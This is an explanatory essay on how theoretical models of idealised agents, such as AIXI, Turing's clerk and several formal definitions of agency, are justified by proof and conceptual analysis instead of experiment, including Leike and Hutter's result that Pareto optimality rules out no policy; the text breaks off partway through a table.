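# How theoretical models of idealised agents are validated without empirical prediction

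## What is a model of an idealised agent, and why can it not simply be tested?

An idealised agent is a decision-maker that exists only as a mathematical description and lacks some of the limits that real decision-makers have. It may have unlimited time to calculate, for instance, or preferences that never contradict one another, or complete knowledge of its own program. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has used such agents since at least the 1930s. Agent foundations is a much younger and smaller field that grew out of research on the safety of artificial intelligence. Its researchers study what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason if it were part of the world it acts on.

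Nobody can test an idealised agent in a laboratory. Researchers in both fields still make confident claims about such agents, and they support them with proofs, conceptual analysis and imagined cases. How well these methods support a claim depends a good deal on exactly what the claim is, so it helps to start with what such a model contains.

### An agent and its environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe the standard set-up in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how good the agent's situation is, and the agent sends back an action. The history is everything they have exchanged so far. A policy is a rule that takes any history and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. For mathematical purposes, the agent is its policy. Similarly,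 the environment fixes the probability of each next observation and reward for any history. It doesn't matter what the agent consists of. Legg and Hutter allow it to be a computer program, a function that no computer could calculate, or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $1 or $0.

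To choose well the player needs some way of ranking the guesses, and the usual ranking is by expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the probability of each possible outcome times its utility, added up over all the outcomes:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × u(outcome)

If one dollar counts as one unit of utility, guessing 1 has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.50, because two fair coins show exactly one head half the time. Guessing 0 or 2 has an expected utility of only 0.25, so an agent that maximises expected utility guesses 1 in every round.

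That player knows the coins are fair. Now suppose the player is unsure, and gives equal probability to two hypotheses: either both coins are fair, or both are bent so that each lands heads 80% of the time. The expected utilities come out like this:

| Guess | If the coins are fair | If the coins are bent | Before any toss | After one toss that shows one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.145 | 0.168 |
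| 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.410 | 0.430 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.445 | 0.402 |

At the start the best guess is 2, even though the player thinks fair coins just as likely as bent ones, because that guess pays so well if the coins are bent. Then the first toss shows one head. Fair coins do this 50% of the time and bent coins 32% of the time, so by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence) the probability of fair coins rises from 0.5 to about 0.61. The best guess switches to 1. The action depends on the history, which is why a policy has to be a rule covering every history and not just a favourite move. (This game is easy in one respect: the player sees the coins whatever the guess, so planning one round ahead is enough. In many environments an agent also has to weigh what an action would reveal.)

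AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, is roughly what you get by replacing the two hypotheses with every hypothesis a computer could represent. It starts with a list of all the programs that could be generating its observations and rewards. It weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so simpler environments count for more, and drops the programs that contradict the history so far. For each possible next action, it then calculates the weighted sum of future rewards, assuming it will choose the best action at every later step. It takes the action with the highest total.

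In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what models like this leave out, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. They note that under some assumptions one can prove that AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer, however large, could run it.

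### Two ways to settle a claim

*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) summarises the classical picture of science. Scientists observe something, look for a theory that explains it, preferably a simple one, and judge the theory by whether it correctly predicts observations nobody has yet made.

A hypothesis by itself hardly ever implies anything about what an observer will see. It has to be combined with auxiliary assumptions about things like how the instruments work and what else might interfere. If the predicted observation fails to appear, then the hypothesis or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is false, so the hypothesis may still be true. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to knowledge in general.

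The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two cases that show how much this matters in practice. Newton's mechanics predicted the wrong orbit for Uranus, but astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. This time there was no such planet and Newton's theory was wrong, and the anomaly had no good explanation until Einstein's general relativity. Astronomers could not tell from either failed prediction alone whether the fault lay in the theory or in their assumptions about the planets.

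A successful prediction is also inconclusive, because a rival theory may imply the same observation. Still, the astronomers had planets to observe, and they could check the suspect assumption separately by pointing a telescope at the right patch of sky.

Mathematics is different on Altair's classical picture. A mathematician derives theorems from axioms by rules of inference, and neither the axioms nor the theorems have to match anything in reality. David Hilbert took an extreme version of this view in an 1899 letter to the logician Gottlob Frege. He wrote that the "points" of his geometry could be any system of things, even love, law and chimney-sweeps. Pythagoras' theorem would hold of them as long as they stood in the relations that the axioms describe. Frege thought that only one geometry, Euclid's or its rival, could be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert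 Controversy* (2007) describes their dispute as a turning point in the development of modern logic.

The numbers in the coin table are Hilbert's kind of mathematics, so they would not change even if every actual player guessed 0 every time.

### Altair's case for "neither"

Altair argued in August 2025 that agent foundations fits neither picture. It studies a real-world phenomenon, agents, and he wants to know how they work, but its methods are almost entirely mathematical, or arguably philosophical. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and he finds it hard even to imagine how an experiment would bear on his work. When people ask what experiments he plans, it sounds to him as if they were asking why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He says he speaks for himself, though he suspects the same is true of the field.

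He has several reasons. The agents he cares about are very powerful ones, and they do not exist. He believes they would be fatally dangerous by default, so building one to see what it does would be a bad trade. Existing AI models are no substitute in his view, because they do not display the phenomenon he wants to understand. (He is happy for other branches of AI safety to experiment on those models, since they ask other questions.)

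His next reason is that the inquiry runs in the opposite direction from chemistry. A chemist observes a phenomenon and looks for the underlying laws, and needs a great deal of data because everyday experience fits far too many possible theories of matter. With AI, Altair argues, people already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the starting conditions of learning algorithms, but not which phenomena will follow. He thinks the answers are already contained in what is known, as the truth of a conjecture is contained in the axioms, and that what people lack is understanding. He also expects agency to be independent of its substrate, so that the same theory would hold for agents made of neurons or silicon. Computation turned out to be independent in this way, and he cites Alan Turing's 1936 work on computability as a precedent.

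The argument can't rest only on the non-existence of powerful agents, because scientists often learn about things they can't study directly by studying similar things. Critics replying to Altair made this point, and named humans and present-day AI models as the obvious examples. The argument depends more on the claim that ordinary experience of agents, plus thought, is already enough to develop the theory. That may be true, as it was for much of the theory of computation. But it relies on the uncertain assumption that agency will turn out to be the same sort of subject, and Altair concedes that the field has yet to work out which mathematical objects are the right ones.

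In replies under the post, Altair explained that by "experiments" he meant things like training models in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, and not all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and he aims for a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years of work he did not yet have such a theory, so there was not really anything to check.

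### Three separate obstacles

"These agents cannot be tested" can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

Sometimes a model cannot be tested only because the agents it describes do not exist yet. If engineers build systems that behave more and more like those agents, it will become possible to observe them, though doing so may not be wise.

Even then, a second obstacle would remain. No machine, however powerful, can run AIXI. It also has to be larger than the environment it reasons about, while every real agent is a small part of its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as an intended gold standard for general AI that nonetheless treats itself as standing outside the world. Testing a prediction derived from AIXI on an actual program therefore requires the auxiliary assumption that the program is close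 enough to AIXI in the respects that matter. If the prediction fails, a defender of the model can always blame that assumption, and will usually have a point, since the program certainly isn't AIXI. Duhem's problem is much worse here than it was for the astronomers, because no instrument can measure whether a program is close enough to AIXI.

The remaining obstacle to testing is that many of these models are norms. Matt MacDermott (2023), in *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, divides agent foundations into normative and descriptive work. Normative work tries to figure out how to build an ideal agent in principle, which he sums up as "The Hunt for Embedded AIXI". Descriptive work tries to understand the agents people encounter. At its most ambitious, it would let someone take the weights of a neural network, or a cell-by-cell model of a squirrel, and identify its goals, if it has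 any. He compares the difference to that between designing a perfect chess algorithm and summarising how some arbitrary algorithm plays. A bad move by the arbitrary algorithm is data for the summary but no objection to the perfect algorithm.

Decision theory has an example of this with real numbers in it. In the early 1950s the economist Maurice Allais asked people to make two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Plenty of people take the sure million in the first choice and the shot at $5 million in the second. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of $5 million, $1 million and nothing. For someone who maximises expected utility, the first preference means

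u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0), which simplifies to 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

The second preference means

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), which simplifies to 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

These contradict each other, so no utilities fit both choices. In an experiment by Slovic and Tversky, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), 17 of 29 subjects chose this way.

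As a descriptive model, expected utility theory made a prediction that failed. That prediction also relied on the auxiliary assumptions that people believed the stated probabilities and cared only about the money, and someone who would be sick with regret at losing a sure million cares about something else. But later studies kept finding the violations, and most researchers no longer regard the theory as an accurate description of how people choose, though it still has wide support as an account of how they ought to choose.

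*Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) recounts how Allais put the two choices to the statistician Leonard Savage over lunch at a Paris symposium in May 1952. Savage had just worked out what became the canonical version of the theory, but his answers violated one of his own axioms. He later thought it over, kept the axiom and reversed one of his two preferences. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he admitted that the original choices still attracted him.

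That move can look too convenient, and Allais did not accept it. He held that if we have independent reason to think people are rational, their conduct is evidence about what rationality permits. The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposes a softer test, which Dietrich and colleagues discuss. It involves explaining the theory to people and seeing whether they then want to change their choices. Results are mixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, business executives who heard the arguments in a 1968 study tended to correct circular preferences but were much less likely to give up Allais's pattern. So conduct may have some bearing on a norm, at least when people have thought about the norm, but counting how many people break it is not enough to refute it.

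DragonGod, a commenter on MacDermott's essay, thinks the whole normative branch is largely misguided, because theories developed without data will mostly fail to describe reality and maximising expected utility may well be unnatural for intelligent systems in this universe. The objection does not apply to a pure norm, which is not meant as a description. But hardly anyone in agent foundations uses the ideal only as a norm. MacDermott himself reports the hope that the ideal will be easier to understand than agents in practice and will supply most of the insight into them, and the objection does apply to researchers who rely on that hope.

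### Three kinds of claim

Much of the confusion clears up if one asks, of any particular statement, what would make it true.

A formal claim is about the mathematical model itself, and proof settles it. In the Two Coins Game, for example, if both coins land heads with the same probability p, guessing 2 wins with probability p² and guessing 1 wins with probability 2p(1 − p). Guessing 2 is therefore better exactly when p is greater than 2/3, and tossing real coins could not overturn this result.

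A conceptual claim is a claim that a formal definition captures an informal idea. Legg and Hutter informally describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They formally define it as a weighted sum of an agent's expected reward in every computable environment whose total reward stays within a fixed bound, with simpler environments given more weight. The claim that this sum measures intelligence is conceptual. Someone who thinks intelligence requires understanding as well as success could accept every theorem about the sum and still reject the definition. Savage's view that a rational person obeys his axioms is also a conceptual claim.

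A claim about real systems is that some result from the model holds for agents that exist or will exist, for example that people choose between gambles so as to maximise expected utility. Deriving such a claim from the mathematics requires a bridge principle, an assumption that links a term in the model to something in the world, such as "the subjects' probabilities are the ones printed on the answer sheet". The choices of Slovic and Tversky's 29 subjects count against the claim that people maximise expected utility, but they don't affect the algebra that makes those choices inconsistent with the theory.

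## How is a formal definition checked against the idea it is meant to capture?

Nobody can prove that a definition captures an informal idea, because a proof would need an exact statement of the idea to compare with the definition, and anyone who had that statement would not need the definition. Researchers have still sometimes settled such a question to almost everyone's satisfaction. The best example is Alan Turing's definition of computation, which Altair cites as a precedent.

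### From a clerk to a machine

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations, usually by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Hilbert had asked whether such a mechanical method could determine, for any formula in a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable. Someone could show that a method exists by producing it, but proving that none exists requires a definition of "mechanical method", because the proof has to cover every possible one.

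Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, reached his definition of computable numbers by asking what a clerk does when calculating. The clerk writes symbols on squared paper, like that in a child's arithmetic book. Turing simplified this process in stages, explaining at each stage why the simplification removed nothing essential to the calculation.

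Turing begins with the clerk's paper, which he reduces to a single long strip of squares, the tape, because working in two dimensions is convenient but not necessary. He allows her only finitely many symbols, since an infinite stock would include some too alike to tell apart. If she needs more, she can write strings of symbols, as everyone does with digits. She can also take in at most B squares at once. Nobody can see at a glance, for example, whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.

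Her states of mind are also finite in number because, as with the symbols, if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. She can write on the tape what she can't hold in her head. Finally, Turing breaks her work into the smallest steps he can. In one step she changes at most one symbol, on a square she is looking at, or moves her attention to a square no more than L squares from one already in view.

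What the clerk does next now depends only on her state of mind and the symbols in front of her. A machine can do the same if it has one internal setting for each state of mind and a rule for each combination of setting and symbols. Suppose the clerk has to add one to a number, starting from its right-hand digit. Her rules fit in a small table:

| State of mind | Symbol in view | What she writes | Where she looks next | New state of mind |
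|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | 0 to 8 | The next digit up | Same square | Finished |
| Carrying | 9 | 0 | One square left | Carrying |
| Carrying | Blank | 1 | Same square | Finished |

To add 1 to the 199 on the tape, she changes the last 9 to 0, moves left, does the same with the other 9, then changes the 1 to 2 and stops at 200. A setting of the machine takes the place of remembering to carry one, and two settings are enough for a number of any length.

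"State of mind" is a vague phrase to use in a definition, so Turing offers a replacement. The clerk could take a break after every step and leave herself a written note explaining how to continue. The definition can then refer to the note instead of her state of mind, and the note consists of symbols on paper, like the rest of her work.

Turing's clerk is herself an idealised agent, who never makes a mistake and never runs out of time or paper. But Turing gives her ordinary eyes and an ordinary memory, and he justifies his definition by pointing out that human memory is limited. So the analysis rests partly on facts about people, though these are so familiar that nobody needed an experiment to establish them.

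### Why people accepted the definition

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a clerk following rules can compute exactly what some Turing machine can compute. It is a conceptual claim, and Turing conceded that all arguments for it are "bound to be, fundamentally, appeals to intuition".

Turing's analysis is one reason to accept his definition. It divides a large, vague question into small premises that a critic can attack one at a time. For example, someone might object that the clerk can jump to a distant square if it carries a special mark. Turing replies by imagining a paper so long that it contains Theorem 157767733443477. To find that theorem again, a reader has to compare the numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking them off in pencil. Recognising a long mark therefore takes many steps, which the machine can also carry out.

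Another reason to accept Turing's definition is that several people defined computation in different ways and arrived at the same class of functions. Alonzo Church used rules for rewriting expressions. Kurt Gödel, following a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations from which one derives a function's values. Emil Post described a worker who moves along a row of boxes and marks them. Logicians proved that all these definitions cover exactly the functions that Turing's machines compute, and Turing outlined the proof for Church's version in an appendix. The agreement with Church is more surprising than the agreement with Post, because Post's worker closely resembles Turing's clerk and Church's definition involves nothing like a tape.

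If each definition were a poor approximation, one would expect them to go wrong in different places. They could still share a mistake, though. The primitive recursive functions include addition, multiplication, powers and most other functions of everyday arithmetic. One way to define them is by building up from counting through a simple kind of recursion. Another is by programs in which every loop runs a number of times known before it starts. These definitions agree perfectly, and as definitions of what a clerk can compute they are both wrong. To see why, list the primitive recursive functions of one number as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, and define

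g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

A clerk can calculate g(n) by looking up fₙ, the nth function on the list, applying it to n and adding one. But g differs from each fₙ at n, so it isn't on the list.

This trick fails against Turing's definition. Some of his machines run forever without giving a result, so the clerk would first have to remove them from the list, and Turing proved that no machine can do this in general. The trick works only if we already assume that the clerk can do something no machine can.

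Gödel's reaction suggests that the agreement between definitions was weaker evidence than Turing's analysis. He rejected Church's definition when Church proposed it in 1934. He remained unconvinced even after others had proved it equivalent to the definition he had helped formulate, until Turing's analysis persuaded him.

The case for the thesis is stronger because nobody has found a counterexample in ninety years. Turing began the search himself by checking that his machines could compute large classes of numbers, including π, e and all the real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. He also defined a number that no machine can compute. It may be possible to find any given stretch of its digits, but finding each new stretch would eventually take a new idea. The number is not a counterexample, because the clerk has to work from one fixed set of rules.

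The definition was also very useful. It led to a negative answer to Hilbert's question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* calls the 1936 paper the founding work of modern computer science. But usefulness is poor evidence that a definition matches the original idea, since the primitive recursive functions are useful too, yet they leave out some computable functions. Usefulness matters more if the aim is to improve on the idea.

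### Replacing an idea and pinning one down

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described explication, the replacement of a vague concept with a precise one that serves the same purposes better. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws or proving theorems) and as simple as the other three requirements allow. The similarity need not be close. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which once included whales, with a narrower one that was far more fruitful. Carnap held that an explication can be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false.

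Turing's definition does well on all four requirements, but most people want to say something stronger about it, namely that it is correct. The logician Georg Kreisel showed in 1967 how one can sometimes earn the stronger claim. His method, now called a squeezing argument, has three steps:

1. Find an exact condition so strict that anything meeting it clearly falls under the informal idea.
2. Find an exact condition so loose that anything falling under the informal idea clearly meets it.
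3. Prove that anything meeting the loose condition also meets the strict one.

One check places the informal idea between two formal conditions, a strict one that is sufficient for it and a loose one that is necessary. If everything that meets the loose condition also meets the strict one, the informal idea must cover exactly the same cases as both. Kreisel's example was logical validity, with "derivable by the standard rules" as the strict condition and "true in every mathematical structure" as the loose one. Gödel's completeness theorem proves that every first-order sentence that meets the loose condition also meets the strict one.

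Turing's argument has much the same structure. A clerk can obviously carry out the table of a machine that looks at one square at a time. If Turing's account of her limits is right, a machine that looks at B squares and moves up to L squares can do anything she can. A one-square machine can provably reproduce the results of any such machine. People still have to judge whether the account of her limits leaves anything out, but they find it much easier to agree that a condition is loose enough than that it is exactly right.

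### Bottle caps, livers and optimisers

Agency has proved harder to define formally. Many researchers approach it through optimisation, which means pushing the world towards some goal, because that seems to be the simpler part of agency.

Under one natural definition, a system optimises for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system were missing or in a random state. Daniel Filan's counterexample, which he owes largely to Abram Demski, is a bottle cap. If the cap were missing or had a hole in it, the water in the bottle would evaporate or spill. The definition therefore counts the cap as an optimiser for keeping water in the bottle, when it is only a rigid object that some other optimiser designed.

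An easy repair is to also require that "it is optimising" be a simpler description of the system than a plain physical one. This excludes the bottle cap, which is very simple to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape. Filan anticipated this repair and gave his liver as a second counterexample. A liver is complicated to describe physically, and without it he would have much less money in the bank, but nobody thinks that it is optimising his bank balance.

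Filan later realised that the definition also errs in the opposite direction, as he explains in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He borrowed the idea from a puzzle about moral responsibility, in which a woman chooses to kill someone, unaware that another person would make her do it if she hesitated. Suppose that a gardener keeps a lawn perfectly trimmed, and a neighbour would take over if he stopped. The lawn would look the same without the gardener, so by the definition he is not optimising it, though he plainly is.

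In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint instead defines an optimising system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances along the way. The bottle cap fails this test because it can't bring back water that has escaped. The gardener's lawn passes whether or not there is a neighbour. The liver is no longer a problem because Flint looks at the whole system and does not try to pick out a part that does the optimising.

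The repaired definition has problems of its own. It seems to include a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts and returns there after a nudge. *Defining optimization* calls such cases boring optimisation and notes that most attempts at a definition let them in. The definition also doesn't separate the agent from its surroundings, which is much of what one wants from a theory of agents. Filan wanted a way to tell from a program's internal workings, before anyone runs it, whether it is optimising, and the definition doesn't provide one.

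### Three accounts of an agent

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) notes that, as early as 1995, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings thought that attempts to find a universally accepted definition of "agent" had failed. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), by contrast, says that the informal definitions are not very controversial. Both may be right, since many people would accept that an agent perceives, acts and has goals, but disagree about how to express this mathematically.

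Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat the question as one about explanation. A device is a system that one describes directly by a rule from inputs to outputs. To describe an agent, one names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it more or less well. An observer who starts with equal confidence in both descriptions can compare them by Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

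They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agent description. When it went in circles for 25 steps, its path was hundreds of millions of times more probable under the device description. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Under the formula, it is almost certainly an agent if the observer's list of possible agents includes some that change their minds, and almost certainly a device if it doesn't.

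*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. Its example is a mouse on icy ground with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse reaches the square it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for heading left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, these figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will head left. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not meet the definition, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

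Kenton and colleagues use the rock example to criticise the earlier definition. Orseau's method considers only what a system does, so it may mistake behaviour that happens to fit a goal for the pursuit of that goal. But Kenton and colleagues' own method has a similar weakness. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), it can find an agent in one version of a causal model and none in another version that is essentially the same.

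Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that no definition can avoid this sort of trouble. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. For example, the boundary of a person holding a stick may or may not include the stick, and a broken thermostat stuck at 20° can count as having the goal of setting the room to 20°. They call the set of choices a reference frame, and they acknowledge that their case is a philosophical argument and not yet a proof.

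On a few familiar systems the accounts compare as follows:

| System | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Abel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stone | Device, because Newton's laws predict its fall more simply than a goal does | Not an agent, because it would not adapt | Depends on which goals count as meaningful |
| A thermostat | Borderline, because both descriptions are about equally simple | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with the process that designed it | Depends on where its boundary lies and what counts as its goal |
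| A trained network that no longer learns | Agent-like in the case of AlphaGo's policy network, because "it wants to win at Go" is far simpler than a list of its weights | Generally not an agent, though the network and its training process together are one | Depends on whether a fixed rule from inputs to outputs counts as adapting |

The bottom row shows a real disagreement about the kind of system that people worried about AI most want a theory of agents to cover. A theorem about agents as Kenton and colleagues define them would not automatically apply to a frozen Go network. Carnap might have accepted both definitions, since one could be the better explication for predicting behaviour and the other for working out a system's incentives. But "agent" would then stand for two concepts, and evidence for one definition would not support the other.

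Turing also left some choices open. He never said how many symbols the clerk has or how large B and L are, but within his finite limits these choices don't change what she can compute. Nobody has found a comparable result for agency. Orseau and colleagues consider a list of devices that looks neutral because it includes every computable one, with more weight on shorter programs, as AIXI does with its environments. But one of those programs is an interpreter for agents, so every agent can also be described as a device, and that description is longer by at most a fixed amount. If the weights also penalise slow programs, the opposite problem appears and everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily, which looks more like tuning than like Turing's analysis.

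A squeezing argument needs a loose condition that every agent meets, and a suitable one is hard to find. Maximising some reward is too loose, because any behaviour, even a stone's, maximises a reward that is always zero. "Would adapt if its actions had different effects" is a better candidate, but anyone who counts the frozen Go network as an agent will deny that every agent meets it.

### Was computation an easy case?

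If computation was unusually easy to formalise, Turing's success may be only weak evidence that agency can be formalised too. Clerks already worked from explicit rules, so he was describing a practice that people had deliberately made exact. A function is also either computable or not, so logicians can compare two definitions by proof. Agency seems to come in degrees, and it belongs to physical things that have no agreed mathematical description. It may not even be definable in terms of inputs and outputs. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that a theory of agency has to start from the thermodynamics of how living things sustain and reproduce themselves. If they are right, the definitions above lack a necessary foundation.

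Computation looks easy to define only in hindsight. The primitive recursive functions could have passed for a good definition, and Gödel doubted the definition he had helped to write. Turing also made the problem easier by studying one person following rules on paper instead of all human thinking. Someone working on agency could likewise pick a narrow part of the idea, such as adapting when the consequences of actions change, and try to capture that part exactly.

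This is a fair answer to the claim that today's confusion proves agency can't be formalised. But it gives little reason to expect success, since ideas that were never formalised must have looked confused at first too. It would be better evidence if separate attempts began to agree. Separate definitions of computation did so about three years after Church's proposal. The definitions of agency in the table span 2018 to 2025 and still give different results for a program that plays Go.

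## What does a correct proof leave open?

Even if researchers agree on an exact definition of an ideal agent and prove that the agent is optimal, their definition of "optimal" may require much less than the word suggests. For example, Hutter correctly proved in 2002 that the agent AIXI has a property called Pareto optimality, but thirteen years later he helped to prove that every other policy has it too.

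### The formula

In round k, an AIXI agent that will live until round m takes the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ(p) 2^(−ℓ(p))

Here a is an action, e is a percept (an observation and a reward), and r is the reward in that percept. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

The last sum is over AIXI's weighted programs, where p is a program and ℓ(p) is its length in bits. It includes every program that would output the percepts e₁ to eₘ if given the actions a₁ to aₘ. Ray Solomonoff proposed this weighting in the 1960s for predicting sequences, and the resulting probabilities are known as Solomonoff's prior.

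The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the last round. Sums and maxima alternate to its left. Each Σ averages over what AIXI might perceive in a round, and each max picks the best action given everything AIXI will have perceived by then. "Arg max" means AIXI takes whichever action leads to the largest total.

Suppose one round remains and only two programs fit the history (in reality infinitely many would). In the first, which is 10 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 0.2 and the right button gives nothing. In the second, which is 13 bits long, the right button gives a reward of 1 and the left button gives nothing. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so the left button scores 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 against 1 for the right, and AIXI presses the left button.

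But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Formally, choosing a language means choosing a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program. If AIXI used a language in which both programs were 10 bits long, it would press right.

### Theorems in AIXI's favour

No agent can do best in every environment, because a policy that suits one will fail in another. Hutter therefore looked for a weaker property. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

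*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves in a few lines that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Suppose another policy did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Every environment has a positive weight, so the other policy's weighted average reward would be higher than AIXI's. But AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest weighted average, so the other policy can't exist. The proof works for any positive weights, so it doesn't depend on giving simpler environments more weight.

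Hutter also proved a stronger version, called balanced Pareto optimality. If a rival does better than AIXI in some environments, its weighted gains there are no larger than its weighted losses elsewhere. This is equivalent to AIXI having the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which uses the same weights. Another theorem covers smaller classes of environments. If some policy can bring its average reward close to the best possible in every environment of the class, then a policy built like AIXI for that class can too. The theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments, because no policy can do this in every one of them.

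Hutter called Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but it doesn't guarantee good results in any particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, even though Google's car system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. A necessary condition would still be useful if it ruled out some bad agents.

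### Every policy is Pareto optimal

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality in that class rules out no policy.

In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, always guessing 1 head is twice as good as always guessing 0. But the class of all computable environments also contains one that gives a reward of 1 in every round if the first guess is 0, and no reward otherwise. Always guessing 1 does worse there, so it is not at least as good as always guessing 0 in every environment.

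The same construction shows that no policy is dominated by another. A rival that does better in some environment must at some point act differently from the policy after a history the two share. Another environment can reproduce that history, then give reward 1 forever if the agent takes the policy's next action and 0 forever otherwise. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". They are always computable, even when the policy is not, because each has to store only a finite history and one action. They also need only finitely many states, so restricting the class to environments with finitely many states would not exclude them.

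Hutter's theorem is still true, but it isn't a reason to prefer AIXI, because an agent that does nothing meets the same criterion. Researchers can guard against this problem by checking what else satisfies a criterion before they spend much time proving that a particular agent does. Filan used a bottle cap to test a definition of optimisation in this way.

The result about intelligence scores is not empty in this way, because many policies score badly under a given prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) carefully limits the claim to AIXI's own prior, under which no other agent has a higher expected reward. The importance of the result therefore depends on that prior.

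### The dogmatic prior

The choice of prior matters little for pure prediction. If Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, changing the universal machine that defines the prior changes the number of errors by at most a constant. The predictor sees each digit whatever it guessed, so it can correct a bad prior, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions and may never correct one.

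Leike and Hutter based a proof on this difference. They start with any computable policy, which they call the dogma, and a small number ε. They then define an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI's ordinary prior would predict for as long as the agent follows the dogma, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new prior gives this environment a weight of ½ and multiplies all the ordinary weights by ε/2. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so the new prior is universal in the same sense as the original.

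Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of digits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and the dogma is a policy that gets every third digit right and the others wrong. It earns an average of 1/3. Let ε be 0.1. While the agent follows the dogma, the punishing environment and the ordinary prior assign the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule never moves the odds between them. They stay at ½ to 0.05, or about 0.909 to 0.091. If the agent has learned that the dogma earns 1/3, its choice looks like this:

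| Next guess | Average future reward if deviation is punished (probability 0.909) | Average future reward under the ordinary prior (probability 0.091) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the dogma | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
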